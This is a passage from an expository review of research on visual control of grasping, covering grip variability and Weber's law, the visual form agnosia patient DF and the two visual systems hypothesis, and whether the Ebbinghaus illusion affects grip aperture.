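In a reply printed with Smeets and Brenner's article, Ganel and his co-authors described a further experiment. Participants lost sight of the object either as they began to move or at the signal to start, before they had programmed the grasp. Variability grew with object size only in the second condition, where they had to plan from memory. Ganel's group had expected this because they think memories of objects come from the perceptual system. They objected that the contact-point theory can explain it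 only by adding that people switch to using size when they grasp from memory. Smeets and Brenner had already given a reason for such a switch: a remembered position, unlike a remembered size, goes out of date whenever the person moves. Both theories can therefore explain the result.

Both also assume that the variability of the grip reflects what the brain sees. Utz, Hesse and colleagues questioned this in *Biomechanical factors may explain why grasping violates Weber's law* (2015). Their 24 participants looked at a block in a mirror and reached behind the mirror to grasp another block where the reflection appeared to be. By changing what participants felt there, Utz and colleagues produced slopes from 0.28, when the hidden block's size was random, to 1.03, when there was no hidden block. They expected Weber's law to appear when the slope was steep, because errors in judging size would then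 affect the grip more. It did not appear in any of the six tasks, and by one measure variability fell as objects got larger in four of them.

Utz and colleagues suggest that the hand's maximum opening limits variability when people grasp large blocks. Someone grasping a small block can leave a narrow or a wide margin, but a large block takes the hand close to its limit, so there is little room to open it wider. To check this, they compared the tasks in which each person opened the hand most and least for the 70 mm block. The openings averaged 131 mm and 112 mm, and variability was lower with the wider opening (6.7 mm versus 9.0 mm). The tasks also differed in other ways, so this result supports the explanation but does not prove it.

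In one task, participants saw a block in one place and had to grasp an identical block in another, so they could not send their digits to the contact points they saw. Utz and colleagues argue that both earlier theories should predict Weber's law here, Smeets and Brenner's because participants needed to use size, and Ganel and colleagues' because such a grasp resembles miming. However, grip aperture did not follow Weber's law.

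The limits of the hand cannot fully explain this, though. In *Grasping tiny objects* (2024), grip variability did not grow with size even among very small objects, while the variability of people's manual size estimates did. The grip was also much more variable than the estimates, so errors in moving the hand may have hidden a small effect of vision.

Bhatia, Löwenkamp and Franz (2022), in *Grasping follows Weber's law*, argue that earlier studies had measured the wrong quantity. The peak opening grows more slowly as objects get larger, so the same variation in grip corresponds to a larger difference in object size when the object is large. Suppose the grip varies by 3 mm for both a small and a large object, but each extra millimetre of object size widens the grip by 0.8 mm near the small object and 0.5 mm near the large one. Dividing the variation by these slopes gives a difference in object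 size of 3.75 mm for the small object and 6 mm for the large one. They applied this correction to a new experiment and to three older datasets, including the one from Ganel and colleagues. In all four, the corrected figure rose with object size, as Weber's law predicts.

This removes the evidence that grasping breaks Weber's law, but it does not show that the brain uses size. If some of the variation arises in the muscles, after the brain has chosen a grip opening, then dividing it by a slope that shrinks for larger objects will make it appear to grow with size even if vision is equally precise for every object. Grip variability combines visual and motor errors with the limits of the hand, so it is a poor guide to the representation until someone can separate them.

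### When different representations produce the same behaviour

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson gave a general reason why such disputes are hard to settle. Psychologists were then arguing about whether people store mental images more like pictures or more like sentences. Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not decide this, because a theory that assumes a different representation can predict the same behaviour if it also assumes a different process that compensates.

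If a theory turns a stimulus into an internal code, changes that code and then produces a response, another theory can mimic it using a different code. The mimic first translates the original code into its own. Whenever the original theory would change its code, the mimic translates back, makes the same change and translates again. It also translates back before responding, so it gives the same response as the original to every stimulus.

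For example, suppose one system for grasping stores the contact points *p* and *q*, and another stores the object's centre, *c* = (*p* + *q*)/2, and its width, *w* = *q* − *p*. Either system can recover what the other stores, since *p* = *c* − *w*/2 and *q* = *c* + *w*/2. The system that stores width can put *w* in place of *D* in the formula for *A*(*t*) and produce the same grip, including the slope of 0.79. If adapting to the prisms has shifted the finger's aim 2 cm to the right and the thumb's 2 cm to the left, this system can reproduce the effect by adding 4 cm to the width and leaving the centre unchanged.

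The argument holds only if the translation works in both directions, so each code must preserve every distinction the other makes. A grip channel that stored only width could not mimic one that stored a pair of contact points, because many different pairs are the same distance apart. The system must also be able to carry out the translation, and the theory must place no other limits on the system's processes. Jeannerod originally proposed that the two channels worked independently, which did limit those processes, so experiments could count against his theory. Once its supporters let the channels exchange information freely, the theory became much harder to test.

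Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth published critiques of Anderson's argument in 1979. Broadly, they objected that a theory of how a system works must do more than match its responses, and that a theory that mimics another's predictions may need a much more complicated process. The prism experiment supports their objections. The contact-point theory predicted that training the digits separately would change the grip. A width-based system can produce the same result, but only with an extra rule that nobody had a reason to propose before seeing that result.

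Timing can also help if a theory specifies how long its steps take. A mimic should sometimes be slower because translation takes time. The fastest corrections during a reach are useful because they leave little time for extra steps, and the digits' brief pursuit of the rotating ball is easier to explain if the brain controls the contact points directly. Transfer between tasks is even more informative because it shows which tasks share whatever changed during learning.

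Measuring brain activity could narrow the choice further. Smeets and colleagues suggest a test that uses eye movements. If an eye movement between planning and pointing shifts the remembered target to the other side of a person's gaze, the brain activity related to the target switches hemispheres. Experimenters could place an object so that only the thumb's contact point crossed over. The pattern of activity should then differ depending on whether the brain remembers two contact points or a single object position.

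Researchers would have to interfere with brain activity to find out whether the movement uses information stored in the brain. Smeets and colleagues predict that stimulating areas which guide a single digit should affect grasping and single-digit movements similarly, as long as both tasks make the same demands on how the digit approaches the surface. The studies they reviewed in 2019 had not matched the tasks in this way. A more precise experiment would change only one stored quantity. Changing a stored contact point should redirect one digit, while changing a stored width should move both digits in opposite directions. Nobody can yet do this in a human brain, although researchers can change chosen activations in an artificial network.

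## Patient DF, who grasps shapes she cannot describe

A woman known as DF makes a better test of limited accessibility than healthy people, who can usually report the size of what they grasp. She lost most of her ability to report shape and size by sight but can still pick things up. In 1988, when she was 34, a badly vented water heater poisoned her with carbon monoxide and she fell into a coma. When she woke, she could not recognise everyday objects or her husband by sight. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, report that she improved somewhat over the following weeks but never regained the ability to identify things by their shape.

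DF has visual form agnosia. In *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* (1991), Milner, Perrett and colleagues found that her intelligence, visual acuity, colour vision and recognition by touch were largely intact. She could describe a screwdriver as long, black and thin, and slowly work out from such features what an object might be, but she could not tell a triangle from a circle.

### Matching and posting, showing and grasping

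People who knew how badly DF saw shapes noticed that she handled objects well. When an examiner held up a pencil, she could not say how it was tilted, but she turned her hand to the right angle as she reached for it. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) formally tested such observations in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*.

In one test, DF faced a slot that the experimenters could set at different angles. When they asked her to turn a card in her hand to match the slot's angle, without reaching towards it, her answers were almost random, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision*. But she had no trouble posting the card through the slot.

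Another test used flat rectangular blocks of a kind that the psychologist Robert Efron devised in the 1960s for a similar patient, who had also been poisoned by carbon monoxide. The blocks differ in their proportions but have the same surface area, weight, colour and texture, so they are hard to tell apart without seeing their shape. DF could not distinguish an oblong block from a square one, or show a block's width by holding her finger and thumb that far apart. But when she reached to pick a block up, her hand opened in proportion to its width.

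Whitwell, Milner and colleagues (2014), in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, tested how well DF, then 57, could grasp objects and indicate their width, and compared her with 24 healthy women. In a dark room, they presented glowing blocks that were 2, 3.5 or 5 cm wide. Each extra millimetre of width increased DF's maximum grip aperture by 0.38 mm, compared with an average of 0.65 mm for the healthy women. When DF showed the width with her finger and thumb, each extra millimetre changed her answer by only 0.06 mm, compared with 0.95 mm for the healthy women.

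Because DF gave only nine of these answers, her true slope could have been as high as about 0.8, judging from the published statistics. About a year later, she gave 30 more answers in normal light. The slope was 0.08, with a margin of error from roughly −0.04 to 0.20. Width therefore had little or no effect on her answers, although it clearly affected her grip.

These tests do well on the two criteria that Shanks and St. John proposed. The first concerns what information controlled the behaviour. Narrower blocks were always longer, so DF's hand could in principle have used length instead of width, but she could not have reported length either, since she could not tell the blocks apart. The second concerns how hard the experimenters tried to draw the information out. They asked DF to compare blocks and also to show widths, which involves the same fingers as grasping and gives an answer in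 the same units. When asked to show 5 cm with her eyes closed, she was as accurate as people with normal sight, which shows that she understood the task.

### Two routes through the visual brain

Goodale and Milner based their two visual systems hypothesis, published in 1992, partly on DF. The hypothesis builds on the anatomy of two main pathways that run forward from the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain where much of the eyes' input to the cortex arrives. The ventral stream goes to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream goes up to the rear of the parietal lobe. From studies of monkeys, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin had proposed in 1982 that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them.

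Goodale and Milner (2006) recall in *One brain* that they began to doubt this division in December 1990. Their first two papers on DF were in press when a Japanese group led by Hideo Sakata reported on neurons in the monkey's dorsal stream that were active during grasping. These neurons responded differently depending on the object's shape and size, information that a system for locating objects should not need. Goodale and Milner proposed instead that the ventral stream serves perception and the dorsal stream controls action. In a 2008 retrospective, Milner and Goodale stress that both streams process the structure and location of objects. The streams differ mainly in how the rest of the brain uses their output.

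On this hypothesis, the ventral stream produces what people consciously see, and lets them remember it, think about it and plan with it. The dorsal stream guides movements only as they happen. DF's problem would then come from damage to her ventral stream. Brain scans published in 2003 supported this. The ventral area that responds to objects in healthy people was badly damaged on both sides of her brain, and what remained of the stream responded no more to line drawings than to scrambled versions of them. But when DF grasped objects, the front part of her dorsal stream was active.

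The hypothesis also explains why a short delay disrupted DF's grasp. When experimenters showed her an object, took it away and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her hand no longer opened in proportion to the object's width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the width after 30 seconds. DF had no general difficulty with miming, since she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. According to Goodale and Milner, she failed after the delay because she had never consciously perceived the object's size and so had nothing to remember.

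Patients with optic ataxia have roughly the opposite problem. The Hungarian neurologist Rudolph Bálint introduced the term in 1909 for a man with damage to both parietal lobes. The man could not accurately point to or grasp things he saw, but he could easily touch any part of his own body that the examiner had touched. Many of these patients can say where an object is and what it looks like, but when they reach for it, they don't turn the wrist or open the hand to fit it.

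A delay helps these patients. When they mimed a grasp a few seconds after seeing an object, their grip fitted its size as well as healthy people's did. On some trials the patient reached for a real object, which the experimenters had secretly swapped for one of a different size during the delay. The patient's hand opened to fit the remembered object instead of the one in front of them. The obvious explanation is that the ventral stream was now guiding the grasp.

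In *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, Goodale, Meenan and colleagues (1994) tested DF and a woman with parietal damage on the same smooth, pebble-like objects. DF placed her fingers where they would not slip, but could not tell whether two objects had the same shape. The other woman could tell the shapes apart but placed her fingers badly. Opposite patterns like these in two kinds of patient are called a double dissociation. This is stronger evidence than DF's results alone, since a single patient might do better at one task only because it is easier.

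### Does DF rely on touch?

DF touches an object when she grasps it, but not when she shows its width with her fingers. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, suggested that this difference explains her results, because touch could make up for her poor vision when she grasps. DF looked at a cylinder in a mirror and reached behind the mirror to where it seemed to be. Her grip fitted the cylinder when a matching one stood there, but when her fingers closed on air, her grip no longer varied with the size of the cylinder she saw.

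The blog post *Patient DF uses haptics* (2012) describes a quick reply from Milner, Ganel and Goodale, who pointed out that the sizes came in random order. DF could therefore learn about the next object from what she had just felt only if the two were the same size. This is a good objection to the idea that she simply repeated her last grip, but Schenk's proposal is subtler. As *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF* (Whitwell and Buckingham, 2013) describes it, touch calibrates the visual cues that relate DF's hand to the object, and this calibration could help with every size, whatever the order.

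In their 2014 experiment, Whitwell and colleagues tested the proposal by making touch uninformative. The cylinder that DF saw in the mirror was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 cm across, but the one she grasped behind the mirror was always 4.8 cm. The table shows how much wider people opened their hands for each extra millimetre in the width of the cylinder they saw.

| Task | DF | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cylinder in plain view | 0.52 mm | 0.60 mm |
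| Grasping behind the mirror, hidden cylinder matches | 0.33 mm | 0.55 mm |
| Grasping behind the mirror, hidden cylinder always 4.8 cm | 0.22 mm | 0.40 mm |
| Showing the diameter with finger and thumb | 0.65 mm | 1.03 mm |

DF's grip still depended on the cylinder she saw. It became less sensitive when touch was uninformative, but so did the grip of the healthy women, by a similar amount. Whitwell and colleagues conclude that DF needs to touch something at the end of the reach, but does not need to get information about size from that touch. They argue that without touch, anyone's grasp becomes a mime, and DF cannot mime a size she has not perceived. Healthy people's results in Schenk's experiment fit this explanation. When they closed their fingers on air, their hand opening increased more steeply with object size than in a real grasp, much as it does when people show a width with their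 fingers. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* (2015), by Whitwell and others, describes an experiment in which DF's grip was also normal when she reached beside a visible object and touched the table.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the mirror experiment. DF could report the diameters of the cylinders fairly well, probably because a wider cylinder is also larger overall. So her grip in this experiment need not have used information she could not report. She had also just made 38 grasps with accurate feedback, and their effect might have lasted into the trials where the hidden cylinder stayed the same.

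The blocks give better evidence against Schenk's explanation of DF's poor answers. If she fails to show a block's width because she gets no feedback, feedback should help. In the later test with 30 answers, Whitwell and colleagues let her pick up the block right after each answer, and the slope was still only 0.08. This makes touch an unlikely explanation for the gap between her grip and her answers, though it may still play a part in her grasping.

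### Do the paired tasks need the same information?

DF's results show limited accessibility only if her hand uses information that she cannot report. Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, doubt that posting a card uses the slot's angle at all. A person could instead steer each edge of the card clear of the nearest edge of the slot, as if avoiding an obstacle. The card would then end up at the right angle without the brain working out the slot's angle.

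To test this with healthy people, Hesse and colleagues used the oblique effect, the tendency to judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. The effect appeared when people turned the card to match the slot, but not when they posted it, even after a delay. Errors in posting depended mostly on how far people had to twist the hand. Goodale and Milner could explain the result for immediate posting by saying that the dorsal stream processes angles without this bias. That wouldn't explain the result for delayed posting, because on their hypothesis movements made after a delay rely on the ventral stream, and so should show the bias.

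The result weakens the slot test as evidence for two separate representations of orientation. Smeets and Brenner's theory raises the same problem for grasping, since a person who aims at two contact points may never use the width that experimenters ask DF about. *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* (Schenk, 2006) had already reported similar results. In both movement and perceptual judgement tasks, DF did well when the task depended on where things were relative to her hand, and badly when it depended on how parts of an object related to each other.

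If Schenk is right, the right question may let DF report the information that guides her hand. This is the most serious objection to treating her as an example of limited accessibility. However, she might have answered the questions about her hand by imagining a reach and reporting on that movement rather than on what she saw. If she could report the positions of both edges of a block, it is also hard to see why she could not hold a finger and thumb that far apart. Experimenters could ask DF where each edge of a block is relative to her resting hand, then calculate the width from her answers. If the calculated widths followed the real ones as closely as her grip does, the information would be reportable.

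### Damage to both streams

Goodale and Milner originally described DF's control of movement as normal, partly because the early studies compared her with few healthy people. Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath (2012) gave three of the original tasks to 20 healthy people of her age and compared their results with her archived ones. DF's grip on rectangular blocks was within the healthy range. She was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card, and she chose less stable places to hold the pebble-like objects.

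DF therefore meets the criterion for a strong dissociation, in which two abilities are impaired but one much more than the other. She does not show a classical dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and the other is normal. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale accept this in their review. When they combined several studies of DF's grasping, they too found a modest but significant impairment in how her grip varied with width, while her estimates of the same widths remained at chance.

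Damage to DF's parietal lobes poses a bigger problem for the anatomical part of the hypothesis. The first report on her mentioned some of this damage. *Structural and functional changes across the visual cortex of a patient* (Bridge, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) measured the thinning of her cortex, which included parts of the dorsal stream on both sides. Damage there can cause optic ataxia, and *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF* (Rossit, Harvey and colleagues) reports her 2010 results on the standard test for it.

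DF pointed to small lights up to 20 degrees to either side of centre. When she could move her eyes, she was as accurate as six healthy people. When she had to keep looking straight ahead, her finger landed too close to where she was looking, and the errors grew as the lights moved further out. Her average error was 3.6 degrees larger than with free eye movements, compared with a difference of 0.1 degrees in the healthy group. Patients with optic ataxia make the same kind of error. DF detected at least nine out of ten lights at every position, though usually more slowly than healthy people.

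In another experiment, the target sometimes jumped 6.5 cm to one side just as DF started to reach. She eventually corrected about 80% of these reaches, close to the healthy average of about 90%, but her movements took nearly twice as long. Her fast corrections, which healthy people make automatically, were severely impaired. Rossit and colleagues conclude that DF has optic ataxia as well as visual form agnosia, and that researchers should stop using her as a model case for separating perception from action.

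Whitwell, Milner and Goodale agree that DF's dorsal stream is damaged but argue that the location of the damage means it doesn't affect her grip. The damaged area, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, helps to guide reaches towards things at the edge of vision. The area that shapes the grip is further forward and still active. They also describe MH, a patient with damage to the area where the lobes meet. His grip was poor when he had to reach towards objects on the affected side, but normal when the same objects were close enough to pick up without reaching. In *Still holding after all these years* (2019), Ganel and Goodale similarly argue that DF and patients with optic ataxia still form a double dissociation if one compares exactly where the damage is and which tasks it affects.

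This reply is reasonable, and DF's good grip in central vision supports it, but it replaces a broad contrast between two streams with a narrower one between particular areas. The other half of the double dissociation has also become less clear. Patients with optic ataxia make most of their errors at the edge of vision, but researchers had mainly tested their perception at the centre. Later tests at the edge found perceptual deficits there too. Jackson, Condon and colleagues, in *Optic ataxia and the dorsal visual steam re-visited*, report that a patient was impaired even when matching what one hand felt with the other, without vision.

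The damage to DF's dorsal stream makes it harder to say which parts of the brain guide her hand, but it does not remove the gap between her grip and her answers, which experimenters measured with the same blocks in central vision.

### Other patients

The hypothesis is about everyone's brain, so it should not depend on DF alone. In 2009, Karnath and others described patient JS, whose stroke had damaged the ventral stream on both sides, closer to the middle of the brain than in DF. Like DF, he grasped objects much better than he could perceive their shape. Because a stroke causes more localised damage than carbon monoxide poisoning, the similarity suggests that DF's pattern is not specific to her kind of injury.

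A more recent case is AC, the subject of *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams in a patient* (2025). He was a 29-year-old student when his heart stopped in 2010. The lack of oxygen left him unable to recognise most objects by their shape, though he still shops, cooks and rides a bicycle in safe places. He relies heavily on colour and small details. When he was shown an apple painted black, he guessed that it was "a ball with a stem".

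The researchers had AC pick up 52 everyday objects, half of which they had painted black. He grasped each object before naming it in one half of the experiment and after naming it in the other. He named all 26 objects in their natural colours but only 4 of the 26 black ones. Eleven healthy men named everything correctly.

AC moved slowly, but his grip was mostly normal. To measure grip, the researchers divided the maximum grip aperture by the gap between the fingers on contact. AC's average ratio differed from the healthy men's only when he had to grasp black objects immediately, and then he opened his hand wider. The researchers suggest that he was leaving an extra safety margin because his ventral stream could not contribute enough in the time available.

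The study adds evidence about familiar objects, which people often pick up using what they know about them as well as what they see. It is weaker evidence than DF's performance with blocks that the hand uses information a person cannot report. The researchers did not ask AC how wide the objects were, so he may have been able to say. An average ratio can also look normal even if the hand opens by the same amount for every object, because ratios that are too high for small objects can offset ratios that are too low for large ones. AC's only MRI scan dates from 18 days after his cardiac arrest, when swelling may have hidden the extent of the lasting damage, and an implanted defibrillator then ruled out further MRI scans.

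### How much the streams exchange

Milner and Goodale never claimed that the two streams work in complete isolation, and later versions of their hypothesis give more weight to exchange between them. In monkeys, a ventral area that processes colour and shape has strong connections to several dorsal areas. Healthy people also grasp blocks more accurately after learning which colour goes with which size.

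AC's results suggest how this exchange might affect a movement. Healthy men took about 4% longer to move when the object was black, and AC took about 18% longer. These percentages are rough because the study's averages do not all agree. AC and the healthy men were slower even when they grasped the object before naming it, although under the hypothesis the dorsal stream mainly controls such immediate grasps. AC may also have slowed down because he was unsure what he was picking up, in which case colour would have affected his caution and not the calculation of his grip.

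Researchers also disagree about whether the dorsal stream has memory. In 2006 Goodale and Milner wrote that it has no visual memory, so acting after even a short delay involves the ventral stream. But in 2014 Hesse and Schenk reported that DF could post a card after a delay as accurately as healthy people, provided that she could see nothing during the delay. In a later review, Schenk and Hesse (2017) reject the claim that the dorsal stream has no memory. The earlier finding that DF's grip fails after two seconds still stands, but it may depend on the task, because miming a grasp at an empty table requires more than storing a position for a few seconds.

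Nobody has measured how much information passes between the streams during an ordinary reach. Patients provide limited evidence, because damage to one stream mainly shows what the other can do without it. The streams seem to exchange enough information that neither alone can fully explain how someone picks up a familiar object, but too little for DF to report the width of a block she is about to grasp correctly.

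### Does conscious vision guide the hand?

Goodale and Milner conclude from this evidence that what a healthy person consciously sees does not directly control the movement. They admit that people find this the hardest part of their theory to accept. Besides the patients, they cite experiments in which visual illusions affected people's judgements more than their grasps.

The philosopher Andy Clark developed the same idea in a 2001 paper. He proposed that conscious vision is for selecting actions on the basis of reasons and memories, and challenged the assumption that it is so detailed because we need the detail to control our movements. For example, you see your cup among several others and decide to pick it up by the handle, but processing you are not aware of determines the exact path of your fingers. Milner and Goodale similarly describe an operator who chooses a rock for a distant robot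 to collect, while the robot uses its own sensors to work out how to reach it.

DF's case supports this view if her hand uses the same processes as everyone else's. But it shows only that a person can grasp without consciously perceiving shape, not that healthy people do. Someone who loses their sense of smell may learn to judge milk by its date, and we would not conclude that other people never smell it. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale answer that DF's grasping depends on sight and touch in much the same way as healthy people's. This is helpful evidence, although her slow movements suggest some differences.

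In *Conscious Vision in Action* (2015), the philosophers Robert Briscoe and John Schwenkler argue that conscious vision does more than select actions. It often supplies spatial information for programming the movement itself, they argue, especially when the action requires deliberate attention, as threading a needle does. Goodale and Milner come close to accepting this for unfamiliar actions. In their 2006 article, they suggest that the ventral stream contributes more while a person is slowly learning a skill and less as the skill becomes automatic. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many of our actions are practised enough not to need that contribution. DF's results cannot settle this, because most of the tests used simple movements she had made all her life.

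In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?* (2020), the philosopher Wayne Wu questions the evidence that the dorsal stream's processing is unconscious. Researchers call it unconscious because people such as DF say they do not see the shapes they are grasping. Wu argues that, given how the visual brain is organised, introspection has no access to visual states in the dorsal stream. If so, people would fail to report those states whether or not they experienced them, so the lack of reports would not be evidence either way.

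Wu's argument depends on Block's distinction between access and experience. The argument does not affect the claim that DF has limited access to the width of a block. But anyone who concludes that she does not experience the width needs a separate reason to think that experience requires the ability to report.

One possible reason is that a state can be conscious only if it is available for rational control, as in Block's definition of access consciousness. Wu responds that this assumes too narrow an idea of access. DF picks up a block intentionally, and information about its width guides her action. Wu thinks this guidance may be the kind of access that matters for consciousness. But the information guides only how her fingers move. Without touching the blocks, DF could not use it to choose the one that would fit through a narrow gap, or to conclude that two blocks were different. Measuring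 her grip cannot settle whether guiding the fingers is enough for experience, because that depends on what consciousness is.

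## Do visual illusions fool the hand?

Researchers have also looked for a gap like DF's in healthy people. The best-known evidence comes from the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks smaller inside a ring of large circles than inside a ring of small ones. If the hand still opens to fit the disc's real size, the information guiding it must differ from what the person sees and reports.

Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995) tested this with 14 people in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*. They placed two thin discs side by side, one in each kind of ring. On some trials the discs were the same size but looked different, and on others they differed by just enough to look the same. Half of the participants picked up the left disc if the sizes looked the same and the right disc if they looked different (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023, *Looking at the Ebbinghaus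 illusion*). The other half followed the opposite rule. Each reach therefore combined a report with an action, because the choice of disc showed how the sizes looked and the grip showed what size guided the movement.

People chose discs according to the illusion, but their maximum grip aperture depended mostly on real size. *Grasping Visual Illusions* (Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues, 2000) puts the two effects at 2.5 mm on judgements and 1.6 mm on grip. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that the visual processes that set the grip are separate from those behind conscious perception.

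The illusion's 1.6 mm effect on grip was still about 65% of its effect on judgements. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* (2022) points this out, yet other researchers often cite the experiment as proof that illusions do not affect grasping. Smeets and Brenner (2006), in *10 Years of Illusions*, break that simplification into four steps and argue that three are doubtful. The 0.9 mm difference between the two effects still needs an explanation. It could mean that the hand uses different information, or only that the experimenters measured judgement and grip in different ways.

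### Comparing two discs but grasping one

Franz and colleagues argued that the difference between judging and grasping came from how the illusion was measured in each task. Participants judged the discs by comparing one that looked too large with one that looked too small, but they grasped only one disc at a time, and the experimenters added up the effects of the two rings afterwards. The two measures are comparable only if a direct comparison produces an illusion equal to the sum of the separate effects.

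Franz and colleagues found that the illusion is about 50% larger when people compare the two figures directly than when they judge one at a time. In their experiment, 18 people adjusted the central circles of two figures on a screen until they looked equal, and also matched a plain circle to each central circle separately. The difference remained when another 12 people made both kinds of comparison within a second, much as Aglioti's participants had compared the discs just before reaching. Dividing Aglioti's 2.5 mm by 1.5 to correct for this difference gives about 1.7 mm, almost the same as the effect on grip.

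In their main experiment, Franz and colleagues showed 26 people one figure at a time. The participants either grasped the disc or adjusted a plain circle on a monitor to match it. Their glasses turned opaque as soon as the hand moved, so they could not correct the grip by sight. The illusion changed grip and judgement by practically the same amount, about 1.5 mm.

### Why raw effects can mislead

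Even when the tasks are matched, a millimetre of change in grip may not be equivalent to a millimetre of change in judgement. The hand typically opens about 0.8 mm wider for each extra millimetre of object size, while people who adjust a circle to match an object change it by about 1 mm. When people show an object's size with finger and thumb without seeing their hand, they tend to exaggerate the difference, widening the gap by about 1.6 mm for each extra millimetre.

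Suppose an illusion makes a disc look 1.5 mm larger, and all three responses rely on this same mistaken size:

| Response | Slope | Raw effect of the illusion | Raw effect divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a circle | 1.0 | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Grip | 0.8 | 1.2 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Showing the size with finger and thumb | 1.6 | 2.4 mm | 1.5 mm |

A researcher comparing the raw effects would conclude that the illusion affected the grip half as much as the fingers' estimate. Dividing each effect by its slope expresses it as a change in real size and removes the difference. This correction assumes that an illusory millimetre affects the response as much as a real one. Each slope is itself an estimate, so its error adds uncertainty to the corrected effect.

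### Are the circles obstacles?

Supporters of separate processing had another explanation for the effect on grip. Haffenden and Goodale suggested in 2000 that the circles affect the hand as obstacles would. In the usual figure, the small circles are closer to the disc than the large ones. The fingers fit into the gap between the disc and the large circles, but the gap is too narrow when the circles are small, so the hand opens wider to go around the whole figure. The grip would then change in the same direction as the illusion, but for an unrelated reason.

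Two earlier experiments on this question had given opposite results. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, repeated them with many more people, 36 in each of four laboratories. A journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, so they could not choose their main analyses to suit the results.

The 144 participants saw one figure at a time, with discs 28, 30 or 32 mm across. They grasped the disc, picked the matching circle from a printed series, and showed the disc's size with finger and thumb, both with and without sight of the hand. Kopiske and colleagues varied the size of the circles and their distance from the disc separately. The average maximum grip apertures were:

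| | Circles near the disc | Circles far from the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Small circles | 69.12 mm | 68.53 mm |
| Large circles | 68.03 mm | 67.97 mm |

The grip was 0.5 mm narrower when large circles were near the disc than when small circles were far away, as expected if the illusion affects the grip. If the circles acted as obstacles in the way Haffenden and Goodale proposed, the grip should have been wider with the large, near circles, because near circles should widen it whatever their size.

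Grip size differed by 1.15 mm between the two usual figures, one with small circles nearby and the other with large circles farther away. Dividing by the slope for grip, 0.92, gives a corrected effect of 1.25 mm. The slopes were 1.19 for matching, 1.41 for showing the size with finger and thumb while the hand was visible, and 1.60 for doing so when it was not. Before correction, the illusion affected grip significantly less than it affected either finger-and-thumb estimate, but not significantly less than it affected matching. After correction, none of these differences was significant.

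The uncorrected data also show why the correction is needed. In five of six comparisons, the illusion had significantly different effects on matching and on the finger-and-thumb estimates. People report what they see in both tasks, so the raw effects, taken at face value, would imply that perception itself used two different sizes.

For each person, Kopiske and colleagues also chose two discs that looked about equal in size when one was surrounded by large circles and the other by small circles. The disc among large circles was on average 1.15 mm wider, so if the hand had followed real size, the grip should have differed by about 1.06 mm. The observed difference was not significant. After correction, it corresponded to about 0.3 mm of real size, and people's matches showed the same small difference. The grip therefore seems to have followed how large the discs looked.

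The correlations were less convincing. If judgement and grip share the same information, people whose judgements are more affected by an illusion should also show a larger effect in their grip. Only five of nine correlations were significant, and the largest was 0.30. Kopiske and colleagues reasonably reply that grip measurements are too noisy to allow high correlations. But their planned analysis favoured no correlation in five cases, and the results mostly favoured a positive correlation only under a different analysis that they adopted later.

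They conclude that the illusion affects grasping and that their results do not support a dissociation. The first conclusion is secure, because the published statistics imply a corrected effect on grip of about 0.8 to 1.7 mm. The second is less certain, because an effect in that range could still be somewhat weaker for the hand than for judgement.

### Does it take two figures?

In a commentary, Robert Whitwell and Goodale objected that only a display with two figures side by side can test the hypothesis. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, answered that Goodale's group had itself used single figures to argue that grasping resists the illusion, and that it raised this objection only after the new results. They also noted that the critics now accepted two of their findings, that the illusion in a single figure affects grip and judgement about equally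 and that obstacles do not explain the effect on grip.

Both sides agreed that Aglioti's tasks were mismatched in the way Franz and colleagues had described. The critics therefore relied on *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception* (Haffenden and Goodale, 1998), in which people showed the size of one disc with finger and thumb. In the critics' reanalysis, the illusion changed these estimates by about 4.7 mm even after correction, far more than it changed the grip. But when the same participants compared the discs directly, the illusion was only about 2.4 mm, although a direct comparison should enlarge it. As Kopiske and colleagues argue, this inconsistency between two measures of perception makes the study a poor basis for comparing perception with action.

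Whitwell and colleagues' 2023 experiment is a stronger reply. They used two figures and had 24 students either grasp one disc or show its size. They corrected for slopes of 0.84 and 1.15, then compared the corrected effects directly. The estimates followed the illusion, but it had no detectable effect on grip. They also tracked eye movements, in case looking back and forth between the figures had strengthened the illusion in the estimates, but people switched between the figures less often before estimating than before grasping.

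This result is hard to dismiss, but it has weaknesses. Participants said "same" or "different" just before they responded, which may have biased their estimates towards that answer. The small circles were also closer to the discs than the large circles were. If a narrow gap made people open the hand less, it could have hidden an effect of the illusion. Whitwell and colleagues reject this because the grip was smaller beside the narrow gap only when the disc there was really smaller. But the grip would also follow real size if the effects of the gap and the illusion cancelled out. Kopiske's data make cancellation unlikely, since moving the circles closer did not narrow the grip. A larger experiment with equal gaps and no spoken judgement would be a better test.

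### An illusion of size without an illusion of position

Smeets and Brenner's theory that the hand aims at two contact points suggests a different explanation. *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* (Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier pencil-and-paper experiment in which the Ebbinghaus figure changed where people judged the disc's edges to be, as well as how large it looked. A hand that aimed at the edges would therefore make an error even if it never used size.

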